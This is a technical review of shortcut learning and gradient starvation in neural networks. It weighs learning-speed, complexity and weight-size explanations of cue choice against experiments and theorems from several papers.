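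A learner-independent measure would also have to count the learner. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) notes that a full description includes the training method, whose length is at most that of its source code and supporting software. Adding this to the prequential codelength gives the length of a complete program that reproduces the labels from the images. The Kolmogorov complexity of the labels, given the images, cannot exceed that length, but it can be far lower. For example, if a computer generated the watermark patterns from a short random seed, a short program could regenerate any number of them, but a network would still have to memorise each one.

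The two kinds of complexity differ most clearly when cues have inputs of different sizes. In the calculation with the four objects, suppose colour has an input of size 3 and shape an input of size 1, so that sharing a colour adds 9 to the similarity and sharing a shape adds 1. The total push is 18 for the colour rule and 2 for the shape rule. The network therefore initially learns the colour rule nine times as fast as the shape rule, even though both rules have the same length and rescaling an input adds at most a few symbols to a program.

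| Measure of complexity | Depends on the learner? | Does making the colour paler change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential codelength | Yes | Yes, if training stops early |
| Size of the smallest network that learns the labels | Yes | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Share of the weight space | Yes, through the network design | Yes |
| Number of units needed | Yes, through the network design | No |
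| Pieces of decision boundary, Lempel-Ziv complexity, length of a written rule | No | No |

Prequential codelength includes learning speed measured in examples, so evidence that it predicts cue choice cannot count against an explanation based on that speed. Learning speed measured in training steps, which the starvation explanation depends on, is still a rival to the measures in the last two rows. If a paler colour makes a network switch to shape, none of those measures can explain the switch. Prequential codelength could fit either outcome, depending on how long the single-cue networks train, so a researcher who uses it has to choose a stopping rule before seeing which cue the network relies on.

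## Whether the slower cue is learned if training continues

Cross-entropy always leaves some gradient, so a network that has learned colour never completely stops learning shape. Longer training can teach it to label a grey digit, which has no colour to go by, without teaching it to label a red 7 as "high", which requires shape to outweigh colour. Whether starvation is a delay or a lasting outcome therefore depends on which of these counts as having learned shape.

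The linear two-cue model keeps learning shape after it reaches 99% confidence, but colour still supplies nine tenths of the margin. The model becomes 99% confident on shape alone when the total margin reaches about 46, which takes roughly $10^{18}$ times as long as reaching 99% confidence on both cues together. Even then, it labels every image by colour when the two cues conflict.

### The end state when both cues always agree

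Training data are *separable* for a linear classifier if some choice of weights labels every example correctly. On such data, without weight decay, the weights grow without limit, so only their direction can settle. Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro showed in 2018 that under gradient descent this direction approaches that of the *maximum-margin solution*, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all solutions that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

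The reason is the fading factor $1-p$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when the margin $m$ is large. If two examples have margins of 5 and 6, the factor for the first is about 2.7 times the factor for the second. If the weights double, the margins become 10 and 12 and the ratio rises to 7.4. After another doubling, it is 55. The examples with the smallest margins therefore supply nearly all the later updates. The sum of these updates eventually becomes much larger than the starting weights, so the weights end up as a weighted sum of those few examples, which is the form the maximum-margin solution takes.

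In the two-cue model every training image has the margin $3w_1+w_2$, where $w_1$ is the weight on colour and $w_2$ the weight on shape. To reach a margin of 1, a classifier that used only colour would need a weight of 1/3, with a sum of squares of 0.111, and one that used only shape would need a weight of 1, with a sum of squares of 1. The smallest sum of squares that reaches this margin is 0.100, at $w_1=0.3$ and $w_2=0.1$. Colour then contributes 0.9 of the margin and shape 0.1, the same 9 to 1 ratio as during training.

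In this derivation, colour dominates because a unit of weight on colour adds three times as much margin as a unit of weight on shape. The derivation does not use learning speed. A static preference for small weights therefore predicts the 9-to-1 split as well as learning speed does, and training from zero weights cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Suppose the model starts with a weight of 5 on shape and none on colour, as if it had learned shape first. It is already 99.3% confident on every training image. Each further update adds three times as much to colour's weight as to shape's, so colour's contribution catches up when the total margin reaches 11.25, and later approaches nine tenths of the margin. Colour catches up at $t\approx 7{,}700$, about 750 times as long as the model needs to reach 99% confidence from zero. The end state therefore doesn't depend on which cue the model learned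 first, but a model trained for any ordinary length of time still follows that first cue.

The outcome is more extreme with squared parameters, $w_1=u_1^2$ and $w_2=u_2^2$. The sum of squares of the parameters is now $w_1+w_2$, which is smallest at a margin of 1 when $w_1=1/3$ and $w_2=0$. The growth law from the two-cue example gives the same limit. When both weights start at $10^{-12}$, the shape weight is always $10^{-8}$ times the cube root of the colour weight, so it grows without limit but its share of the margin tends to zero. For the model to be 99% confident on shape alone, the colour weight would have to reach about $10^{26}$. The time needed grows exponentially with the margin, so the model would eventually learn shape in theory, but no training run could last long enough.

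### When the model memorises the exceptions

Most research on this question uses an easy cue that is sometimes wrong, called a *shortcut*, and a harder *core cue* that is always right. An ideal classifier would use only the core cue. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that ordinary training does not find this classifier because it ends in a maximum-margin solution.

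In one experiment, a linear classifier learned from 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was the core cue, with a value of +1 or −1 that always matched the label. Another was the shortcut, which matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. On test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, accuracy stayed below 50% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. By then the training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so training had not stalled. The model was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut held and about 30% of those where it failed. It classified both groups perfectly on the training set because it had memorised the exceptions from their noise.

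The weight-size argument applies here because using the shortcut and memorizing its exceptions can take a smaller sum of squared weights than using the core cue. The core cue alone gives every example a margin of 1 with a weight of 1, so its sum of squares is 1. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1 but leaves the exceptions with a margin of −1. The classifier can raise each exception's margin by 2 by adding a tiny weight to every noise input, matched to that example's random values. With $k$ exceptions and $d$ noise inputs, this adds about $4k/d$ to the sum of squares, or 0.04 for 10 exceptions and 1,000 inputs. The added weights also shift the margins of the other examples at random, and allowing for that might raise the total to 0.2, still far below 1.

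Their Theorem 1 gives precise conditions for this. If fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, there are enough noise inputs for the number of exceptions, and the shortcut input is large enough, then the maximum-margin classifier almost certainly relies more on the shortcut than on the core cue, and so does worse than chance on new exceptions. A corollary extends the result to classifiers with fewer weights than training examples, even though earlier work had blamed shortcuts on an excess of weights.

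This limits how much exceptions to the easy cue can help a model learn the slower one. Once the model has memorised the examples that the easy cue gets wrong, as Shah and colleagues' networks mostly had, the gradient from those examples shrinks like the gradient from the rest.

Puli and colleagues propose changing the loss so that training ends with a different classifier. A classifier that uses only the core cue gives every example the same margin, whereas one that uses the shortcut gives larger margins where the shortcut is right. They prove (Theorem 2) that, on the same data with fewer input dimensions than examples, a linear classifier with exactly equal margins must put all its weight on the core cue. They therefore designed *margin control* losses, which fall as the margin grows up to a threshold and rise beyond it. One version computes the cross-entropy after multiplying the margin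 by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. They report that on several image and language tasks these losses did as well as or better than methods that train a network twice to counter shortcuts, and needed no shortcut labels during training.

Theorem 2 depends on the exceptions. In the two-cue model every image has the same margin, whatever the weights, so requiring equal margins does not favour shape. Training from zero to any fixed margin would give the 9-to-1 split again. Margin control can help a network drop a cue that is sometimes wrong, but it does not favour either of two cues that are always right.

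Their experiment also does not establish the role of learning speed. Multiplying the shortcut by ten lets the network use it with smaller weights and learn it faster, and they chose the factor partly because experiments had found that networks usually learn shortcuts first. The theorem depends only on the smaller weights, because it concerns the end state of training.

### Large and small groups of images

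In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue that the maximum-margin solution cannot be the whole explanation. They model the training data as clusters of points and study a linear network trained with squared error. In a set of coloured digits where most low digits are red and most high digits are green, the red low digits and green high digits would form large clusters and the exceptions small ones.

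Write $\pi$ for a cluster's share of the data, $\mu$ for the distance of its centre from zero, and $V$ for the average variance within clusters. If the centres lie at right angles to one another, the direction through a cluster's centre has the neural tangent kernel eigenvalue $V+\pi\mu^2$, which sets how fast the network learns it. After training, the size of the network's coefficient on that direction is

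$$\frac{\pi\mu}{V+\pi\mu^2}.$$

The coefficient rises with $\pi$, so the network learns larger clusters faster and also gives them more weight at the end of training. The formula describes the best linear function under squared error, so the result does not depend on the order of learning. The table applies the formula to four clusters, two per class, with shares of 45% and 5%.

| Variance $V$ | Share $\pi$ | Distance $\mu$ | Speed (eigenvalue) | Final coefficient | Output at the centre |
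|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 2 | 2.8 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 5% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 45% | 4 | 8.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 45% | 2 | 1.81 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 2 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

Moving the large cluster's centre $\mu$ from 2 to 4 makes the network learn it about three times as fast but lowers its coefficient. Lim and colleagues list this as a limitation, because speed then no longer predicts the final weight, and they describe the coefficient as scaling inversely with $\mu$. In the formula, the coefficient rises with $\mu$ until $\pi\mu^2=V$ and then falls, and it scales inversely with $\mu$ only for distant centres. The output at the cluster's centre, which is the coefficient times $\mu$, rises throughout. For inputs whose size along a direction is typical of its cluster, speed and final weight therefore conflict less than the coefficient alone suggests.

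Whether the gap between large and small clusters lasts depends on the scatter within them. With almost no variance, the network learns the large cluster much faster, but the final coefficients are nearly equal, so starvation would only delay learning the small one. With a variance of 1, the gap lasts, because scatter makes large weights add error on every image, while fitting a small cluster reduces the error on only a few. The preference is partly justified, because where clusters overlap, an image is more likely to belong to the larger one, so an ideal classifier would favour it too.

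To test the maximum-margin explanation, Lim and colleagues add a penalty $\frac{\beta}{2}f^2$ on the network's output $f$, as in spectral decoupling. They prove that as $\beta$ grows, the ratios between the coefficients approach those under squared error, which already favour the large clusters. A short calculation shows why. A strong penalty keeps $f$ small, and for small $f$ the cross-entropy is about $\log 2 - yf/2$. Adding the penalty gives

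$$-\frac{yf}{2}+\frac{\beta}{2}f^2=\frac{\beta}{2}\left(f-\frac{y}{2\beta}\right)^2-\frac{1}{8\beta},$$

which is squared error with targets of $\pm1/(2\beta)$. In a simulation with a small nonlinear network and four clusters in a plane, a penalty of 1.0 already gave the same boundary as squared error.

This fits with the theorem on equal margins. Squared error also pushes a classifier towards the same margin on every example. In Puli and colleagues' data the core cue has no noise, so a classifier can reach equal margins exactly by using that cue alone. When the clusters are scattered, no linear classifier can do so, and the best compromise favours the large clusters. How well margin control works should therefore depend on how cleanly the core cue can be read from the input.

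Lim and colleagues also examined a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and of faces, and found that its kernel aligned better with a shortcut labelling than with the true labels. But they chose that labelling from the network's predictions on test images, so the labelling's agreement with the network is not independent evidence that the kernel caused the network to rely on the shortcut.

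### Exceptions in fresh data

A network can't memorise the exceptions if every training step uses new examples. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks this way in *Complexity Matters*, using lists of +1s and −1s as inputs. In one task, the label was the product of ten particular entries (the core cue), and the shortcut was the product of four others. They controlled how often the two products agreed. At the start of training, the gradient signal for a product falls rapidly with the number of entries in it, so the shortcut was much easier to learn.

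The networks eventually learned the core cue, and Qiu and colleagues report a perfect fit even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. The shortcut delayed learning, and they measured the delay as the number of training epochs until the network's answers correlated at 0.95 with the core cue. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, though even a shortcut almost as complex as the core cue slowed learning. Making the shortcut more reliable had little effect on the delay up to a threshold, beyond which the delay rose sharply. When the data were limited, slower learning of the core cue also meant worse final performance.

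They explain the delay by supposing that the network has fully learned the shortcut and nothing else. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of exceptions. As with Chou and Hoang's 90% cue, the fading factor is then $\varepsilon$ on the examples that fit the shortcut and $1-\varepsilon$ on the exceptions. The core cue is right in both groups, so its signal is the sum

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)=2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

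Without the shortcut, the core cue's signal would be 1/2, so the shortcut multiplies it by $4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The two terms have opposite signs for the shortcut and cancel, so the shortcut stops growing. The core cue keeps 36% of its signal with 10% exceptions and about 4% with 1%. This signal stays at that level until the network begins to learn the cue, whereas in the redundant case it keeps shrinking.

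*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves part of this picture for a network with one hidden layer, without linearising it. The label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign (the *XOR* function), and neither input predicts it alone. The shortcut is a third input that usually matches the label. The network's response to each cue grows roughly in proportion to its current size, but the shortcut's direct correlation with the label adds a steady term to its growth. The corresponding term for XOR is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so the shortcut grows faster at first. The large margins it produces then shrink the gradient, and the growth of XOR almost stops.

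They prove that accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% on the exceptions, after about as many steps as a network would need to learn XOR with no shortcut present. The theorem assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. It covers only that length of training, so it proves a severe delay but not a permanent one.

When the share of exceptions stays constant, the evidence is a set of simulations and an idealised calculation. In simulations with 100 inputs, the shortcut's weights first grew and then shrank if the exceptions were common enough, and several hidden units picked up XOR at around step 500. The calculation follows a single hidden unit that starts with the shortcut fully learned. It gives the time until the weights for XOR overtake those for the shortcut as

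$$\tau^*=\frac{\ln\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\right)}{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\gamma^*},\qquad \gamma^*=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

where $w_0$ is the initial size of the XOR weights and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The table uses $w_0=0.001$.

| Share of exceptions | Core signal left by the shortcut | Time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 17 |
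| 10% | 36% | 18 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.40% | 571 |

When exceptions are rare, cutting their number to a tenth makes the wait nearly seven times as long, and with no exceptions the formula gives no crossing. So in this model, the delay gradually becomes permanent as the two cues approach perfect redundancy.

The times for 25% and 10% are similar because one unit carries both cues. The output weight that the unit built up while learning the shortcut also multiplies the gradient for XOR, and a more reliable shortcut produces a larger weight. But in the simulations separate units learned the two cues, so this weight may not speed up XOR learning in real networks. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a full analysis to future work.

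In both studies, the shortcut is the simpler rule and is learned sooner. Qiu and colleagues even define a cue's complexity by how gradient training learns it. The delays therefore fit both accounts of cue choice.

### What happens to the shortcut afterwards

Learning the core cue did not erase the shortcut in either study. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the hidden units still represented the shortcut by retraining only the last layer of their networks to predict it. When the shortcut had been reliable, the retrained layer could still predict it after long training, even with a penalty on the weights. When the shortcut had been right only about 60% of the time, its representation faded as the network learned the core cue.

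Their explanation starts from the loss. If the core cue contributes $c$ to the margin and the shortcut contributes $s$ where it is right and $-s$ where it is wrong, the best $s$ for a given $c$ satisfies

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+e^{c+s}}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+e^{c-s}}.$$

At $c=0$ the solution is $s=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 2.2 for 10% exceptions. For large $c$ the equation reduces to $e^{2s}=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, so the best $s$ falls only to half its starting value, or 1.1 here. On this calculation, a reliable shortcut keeps a sizeable weight however long training lasts. The paper instead states that $s$ goes to zero as $c$ grows without limit, and that the shortcut survives because training stops before then. For a shortcut that is right 60% of the time, the calculation gives a final value of 0.2, which matches the fading the paper reports.

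Keeping the shortcut does little harm once $c$ is much larger than $s$, because the network then follows the core cue when the two cues conflict. In the linear model with redundant cues, by contrast, colour's share of the margin stays at nine tenths. Half of the core signal in the fresh-data calculation comes from exceptions, where more weight on the shortcut makes the answer worse.

Qiu and colleagues also found a case where the network learned parts of both cues at the same time, rather than finishing the shortcut before starting on the core cue. This happened when both cues were *staircase* functions, which combine a single input, a product of two inputs, a product of three and so on, so that learning the early terms helps with the later ones.

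### Training sets that repeat

Results are less regular in ordinary training, which goes through a fixed set of examples many times. In the parity experiments of Chou and Hoang, the networks that stopped relying on the easy cue did so after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes through the data. Under a stronger weight penalty (0.4 instead of 0.1), 21 of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads learned the true rule at some point in training, but 15 of them later went back to relying almost entirely on the easy cue, and only six kept the true rule.

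The successful networks mostly dropped the mechanism for the easy cue, which came from the largest number in the list. A one-layer network that relied on this cue put 99% of its attention on that number. With the 90% cue and the weaker penalty, the two-layer, two-head networks that succeeded ended with about 22% of their attention there, close to the 20% that an even spread over five numbers would give. The networks that failed ended with 62% of their attention there.

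One of Chou and Hoang's results is hard to reconcile with the fresh-data experiments. A shortcut that carries no information should take no signal from the core cue, and in Qiu and colleagues' experiments a shortcut only slowed the learning of the core cue. But Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks did worst when the shortcut was uninformative. In a version with three labels, the easy cue was the first number's remainder after division by 3. Of the two-layer, two-head networks, 93% succeeded when that cue was right 15% of the time and 90% when it was right half the time, but none succeeded when it was right a third of the time, which is chance. The difference may arise because a fixed set of 16,384 lists can be memorised, and a network that has memorised the labels has little training loss left to push it towards the rule. Chou and Hoang instead attribute the failure to the absence of a large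 gradient from the exceptions to the easy cue. Extra depth did not help on every task. When the easy cue was the largest number's remainder, one-layer networks succeeded in up to 50% of runs and two-layer networks in at most 27%.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the outcome depends on how many examples each update uses. They treat each training example as a player in a game. Its two strategies are to push the weights towards a part of the network that handles the core cue or towards a part that handles the shortcut. A player's payoff is the fall in its own loss. Players move to whichever strategy had the higher payoff in the last round, and occasionally one switches at random.

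They prove that all players end up with the shortcut strategy if every update averages over the whole training set (*full-batch* training), and with the core strategy if updates use small random batches. In full-batch training, a few players that switch to the core strategy are outnumbered in every update, so they gain little and switch back. With small batches, a few such players can land in the same batch by chance and determine the whole update. If the core strategy has the higher payoff when a whole batch follows it, they outperform the rest, and others then adopt it. When the training set is large, moving all players back to the shortcut strategy takes far more random switches than moving them to the core strategy did.

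The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the two parts of the network already exist and stay separate, and it uses a simplified payoff formula that the paper says matches real mini-batches approximately. The model also assumes that strengthening the shortcut lowers the margin of the players that follow the core cue, so those players behave like exceptions and the result does not apply to redundant cues.

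The experiments used coloured digits in which colour matched the label 90% of the time. The networks learned colour quickly, and the digit became the dominant cue only later. Li and colleagues measured shortcut bias on pairs of images that agreed on one cue and differed on the other, and found that smaller batches reduced it while adding random noise to the images increased it. The gradients for individual images still grouped by colour after full-batch training, but grouped by digit after training with batches of 128. Accuracy on new images of the same kind was 97.1% and 98.1% respectively, but this comparison is weak evidence of which cue the networks used, because colour was usually right on those images too.

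These results support the prediction about batch size, but the number of updates could also explain them. One pass through 60,000 digits takes about 470 weight updates with batches of 128, but only one with full-batch training. If the two networks trained for similar numbers of passes, the small-batch network had far more steps to learn the slower cue, and the fresh-data experiments suggest that extra steps alone would favour the digit. Comparing the networks after equal numbers of updates would separate the two explanations.

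## Experiments that change a cue's learning speed but not its rule

In most of the experiments so far, the cue that the network learned fastest also had the simplest rule, so either speed or simplicity could explain the result. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by changing how fast a network learns a cue without changing the cue's rule, or by matching the learning speeds of two cues whose rules differ in complexity. The table gives the predictions for three designs. Its last column covers a preference for small weights, as in the maximum-margin solution, because this preference can also affect which cue a network uses.

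| Design | If learning speed decides | If a fixed complexity ranking decides | If weight size decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge one cue's input, for example with a brighter colour or a bigger object | Reliance shifts to the enlarged cue | No change | Reliance shifts to the enlarged cue |
| Teach the slower cue first, then let both cues predict the label | The network keeps using the slower cue, if it already fits the labels well | The network returns to the simpler cue | The network returns to the cue with the larger input, perhaps very slowly |
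| Match the cues' learning speeds while one rule stays more complex | The network uses both cues, or chance decides | The network uses the simpler cue | The network uses the cue that needs smaller weights |

Enlarging an input changes both learning speed and weight size, so it cannot separate their effects. Changing the training order avoids this problem because the inputs and the rules stay the same.

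### Enlarging one cue's input

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set a cue's predictivity and its availability separately. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, one for a more reliable *core* cue and one for a *shortcut*. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The sign of the number predicts the label, so $\mu$ sets the cue's predictivity. The cue is right 90% of the time when $\mu$ is 1.28 and 85% of the time when it is 1.04. In the main experiments, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6 within each class.

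The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is

$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $z_s$ and $z_c$ are the hidden numbers for the shortcut and the core cue, and $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. The *amplification* $\alpha_s$ stretches the shortcut without changing how often it is right.

The researchers tested each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers. If the network's answers are $\hat y_i=\pm1$, its reliance on the shortcut is

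$$\frac1n\left(\Bigl|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Bigr|-\Bigl|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Bigr|\right).$$

A network that follows only the shortcut scores 1, one that follows only the core cue scores −1, and one that weights them equally scores 0. The *shortcut bias* is this score minus the score of the ideal classifier. The ideal classifier comes from linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that is optimal for data of this kind. When the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core cue 90%, the ideal classifier gives the core number about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut number.

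Fully connected networks trained on 3,200 examples with squared error relied more on the amplified cue when both cues were right 90% of the time. With enough amplification, they relied more on that cue even when it was less predictive than the other. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger with rectified linear or tanh hidden units than with linear ones.

Amplifying a cue, like changing a colour's vividness, does not change the rule's length, the number of boundary pieces or the number of units needed, but it affects the size of the weights and the share of weight space that implements the rule.

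When the two cues are equally predictive, they tie in a fixed ranking by rule length, so the ranking neither predicts the bias nor conflicts with it. The result with a less predictive shortcut is harder to explain with that ranking, because the core rule is just as short and fits the data better. But the experiment does not show whether amplification could make a network prefer a complex rule to a simple one, which would contradict the complexity account.

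Linear networks show almost no bias here, whereas the linear classifier in the two-cue model gave colour nine tenths of the margin because its input was three times as large. The difference comes from the data. In the two-cue model, colour and shape always agree, so many combinations of weights fit equally well and training picks the one that favours the larger input. In the artificial data, the two numbers vary partly independently, so only one linear function minimises the squared error. If the experimenters double a cue's amplification, halving its weight gives the same function. A linear network may learn the amplified cue sooner, but because it can represent only linear functions, it ends up with the same mixture of cues if training lasts long enough.

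Hermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with their images of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two hidden numbers. They enlarged the circle from one to five times a base area of 400 pixels while keeping the two colours equally predictive of the label. As the circle grew, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, became more biased towards its colour. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards its colour even when that colour predicted the label less well than the square's.

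The length of the rule "look at the circle's colour" does not depend on the circle's size. But a network could also use a simpler rule, the average colour of the whole image, which does not require telling circles from squares. As the circle grows, this average gets closer to the circle's colour. A supporter of the complexity account could therefore say that enlarging the circle helps the network because it makes this simpler rule agree better with the circle's colour.

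Tests on photographs change even more factors at once. In images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, ResNet-18 relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background and turning the background grey each improved accuracy on images where the bird and background did not match. Enlarging the bird comes closest to changing only the input size. Removing patches or colour also removes information, so those results do not isolate the effect of learning speed.

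In a further experiment, the researchers kept the amplifications equal and passed the core cue through more layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input. Trained networks relied more on the cue that had passed through fewer layers. Extra layers make a cue's rule longer and presumably slower to learn, so this result fits both accounts.

### What the kernel theorems prove

The paper also offers an explanation based on the neural tangent kernel. After training, a very wide network's output is a combination of patterns called the kernel's *eigenfunctions*. Hermann and colleagues derived these patterns for two-layer networks, assuming that the examples in each class lie very close to the class average.

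For a linear network there is only one pattern. Written in terms of the hidden numbers, it is proportional to

$$a_1^2\mu_1z_1+a_2^2\mu_2z_2,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the amplifications. With equal predictivity and amplifications of 3 and 1, the first cue gets nine times the weight of the second. This is the 9 to 1 ratio of the two-cue model, as one would expect, because squeezing each class to a point makes the cues redundant.

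Theorem 3 states that linear networks are unbiased. It measures bias by rescaling each cue and taking the derivative, with respect to that cue's scale, of the agreement between the original and rescaled predictions. With a single pattern, rescaling a cue only multiplies the whole prediction by a constant, so the prediction's shape doesn't change and every derivative is zero. The theorem therefore does not show that a linear network uses both cues equally. The linear networks in the experiments were nearly unbiased for a different reason, namely that their cues were not fully redundant.

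For rectified linear units, the researchers replaced the kernel with a quadratic approximation, which has two patterns. The first eight derivatives are equally large for both cues. At the ninth, the difference between the sensitivities $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ is

$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|=\frac{5670}{\|A\mu\|^{18}}\,(a_1a_2\mu_1\mu_2)^8\,(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2),$$

where $\|A\mu\|^2=a_1^2\mu_1^2+a_2^2\mu_2^2$. With equally predictive cues, the network is more sensitive to the one with the larger amplification. When the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core cue 90%, the formula favours the shortcut once its amplification is more than 1.24 times as large.

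The theorem gives the direction of the effect but little information about its size, which could be very small because the effect first appears in the ninth derivative. It also does not support an explanation based on learning speed, because the two patterns have the same eigenvalue, so the network learns them equally fast, and the theorem concerns the function at the end of training. The 2021 starvation theorem does not explain these experiments either, because its definition of starvation never applies under squared error.

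### Training on each cue alone

The simplest way to check whether a network prefers the cue it learns faster is to time how long it takes to learn each cue alone, then train it on both together. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) did this in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, using small black-and-white images in three classes. One cue was a scatter of 27 pixels, which were spread evenly or gathered in the centre or the corners, depending on the class. The other was a set of three symbols placed at random: two "x" and one "+", one "x" and two "+", or three "+". The symbols also used 27 pixels, so the two cues covered equal areas.

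| Training images | Passes through the data until training converged | Accuracy on new scatter-only images | Accuracy on new symbol-only images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter only | 95 | 99.3% | 33.5% |
| Symbols only | 849 | 38.7% | 100% |
| Both cues | 46 | 96.2% | 33.3% |
| Both cues, 23% of scatters wrong | 70 | 77.4% | 85.0% |

The accuracies are for networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, and chance accuracy is one third. When both cues were present, the network used the scatter and learned nothing measurable about the symbols, even though the symbols alone gave perfect accuracy. Networks with up to ten hidden layers behaved similarly.

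Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that training settles on whichever solution it can reach in fewer steps. The timings fit this explanation but do not rule out the complexity account. The paper defines a cue's complexity as the number of training iterations needed to learn it, so complexity and speed are the same thing under that definition. By other measures, the symbol rule is also more complex, because the network has to recognise shapes anywhere in the image and count them.

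Too little training time could also explain why the network learned none of the symbol rule. Training with both cues stopped after about 46 passes, and symbols alone needed 849 to converge. The last row of the table makes this explanation less likely. When 23% of the scatters were wrong, the network reached 85% on symbols after about 70 passes, so it could learn much of the symbol rule quickly. With perfect scatters, it learned none of the rule in 46 passes, which suggests that the scatter was suppressing the symbols, as gradient starvation predicts. Training a network on symbols alone for 46 passes would test this directly.

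### Teaching the harder feature first

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) reversed the order of learning without changing either rule. Their networks received 32 binary inputs and were trained to output two statistically independent features, each through its own output unit. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

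In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), all the networks learned both features perfectly, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

To see whether this was due to learning order, they trained some networks on the hard feature until it converged and only then added the easy feature. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Training on the easy feature first made almost no difference, since networks learn it first anyway. So learning order explains only part of the gap.

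The remaining gap in explained variation appears to come from the number of ways to compute the hard feature. A network can compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on" through different intermediate steps, which produce different activity in the hidden layer. A single number for the hard feature misses most of that variation. When the researchers counted the variation explained by all 16 patterns of the four inputs, the gap vanished for networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases slightly reversed. A large gap remained for networks that learned both features together, so closing it took both reversing the learning order and counting all 16 patterns.

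The inputs and rules are the same in both orders, so the weight sizes each rule needs stay fixed, as does every measure of complexity that does not depend on training. In that respect this manipulation is cleaner than amplification, but it does not test cue choice. Each feature has its own label and loss, so a confident answer about the easy feature does not shrink the error on the hard one, and gradient starvation cannot operate in its usual form. The measured quantity also differs from reliance. The researchers found that a small push to the hidden layer could reverse the network's answer about the hard feature without changing its answer about the easy one, so a feature can explain little of the variation and still fully control its own output.

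Teaching the hard feature first also does not completely remove the easy feature's head start. A linear classifier could read the easy feature from the hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Random weights pass a single input through almost intact, whereas a network has to learn to compute the parity of four inputs. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that, when several cues were redundant, networks tended to enhance whichever was easiest to read from the untrained network, sometimes even when another cue predicted the label better. Unused cues became weaker than before training, though they often remained partly readable. This readability depends on the architecture and the random weights, so it does not measure rule length or show the order of learning.

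An image network can learn one feature fastest but represent another most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network to report the colour, texture and shape of objects. Both learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Networks without shortcut connections between layers represented colour most strongly, but ResNets, which have these connections, represented shape most strongly. When each image contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape. In the networks with binary inputs, dropout combined with the Adam optimiser could also produce a slight preference for the hard feature.

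### Making texture unreliable early in training

Park and colleagues changed the order in which networks learned competing cues for the same label. In one test, they trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with textures. At first, the texture matched the label in a chosen share of images. Training then continued on images where it always matched. The table shows the average results on images where texture and object disagreed.

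| Texture reliability in the early phase | Accuracy on the object before the second phase | After one pass | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Networks first trained on images with unreliable texture used the object, at least to some extent. One pass through images whose texture perfectly predicted the label removed most of that benefit, and after 48 passes every network followed the texture on every image where texture and object conflicted. Degrading the early images while keeping texture perfectly predictive did not help, so the benefit came from breaking the link between texture and label.

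The second phase used the same rules, input sizes and training images regardless of what had come before. The common endpoint therefore fits a fixed ranking of cues, whether by complexity or by input size. It is not strong evidence against gradient starvation, because the object cue must account for the labels before it can starve texture, and these networks still got most conflicting images wrong when the second phase began. Their loss was probably high enough to leave a large gradient for texture.

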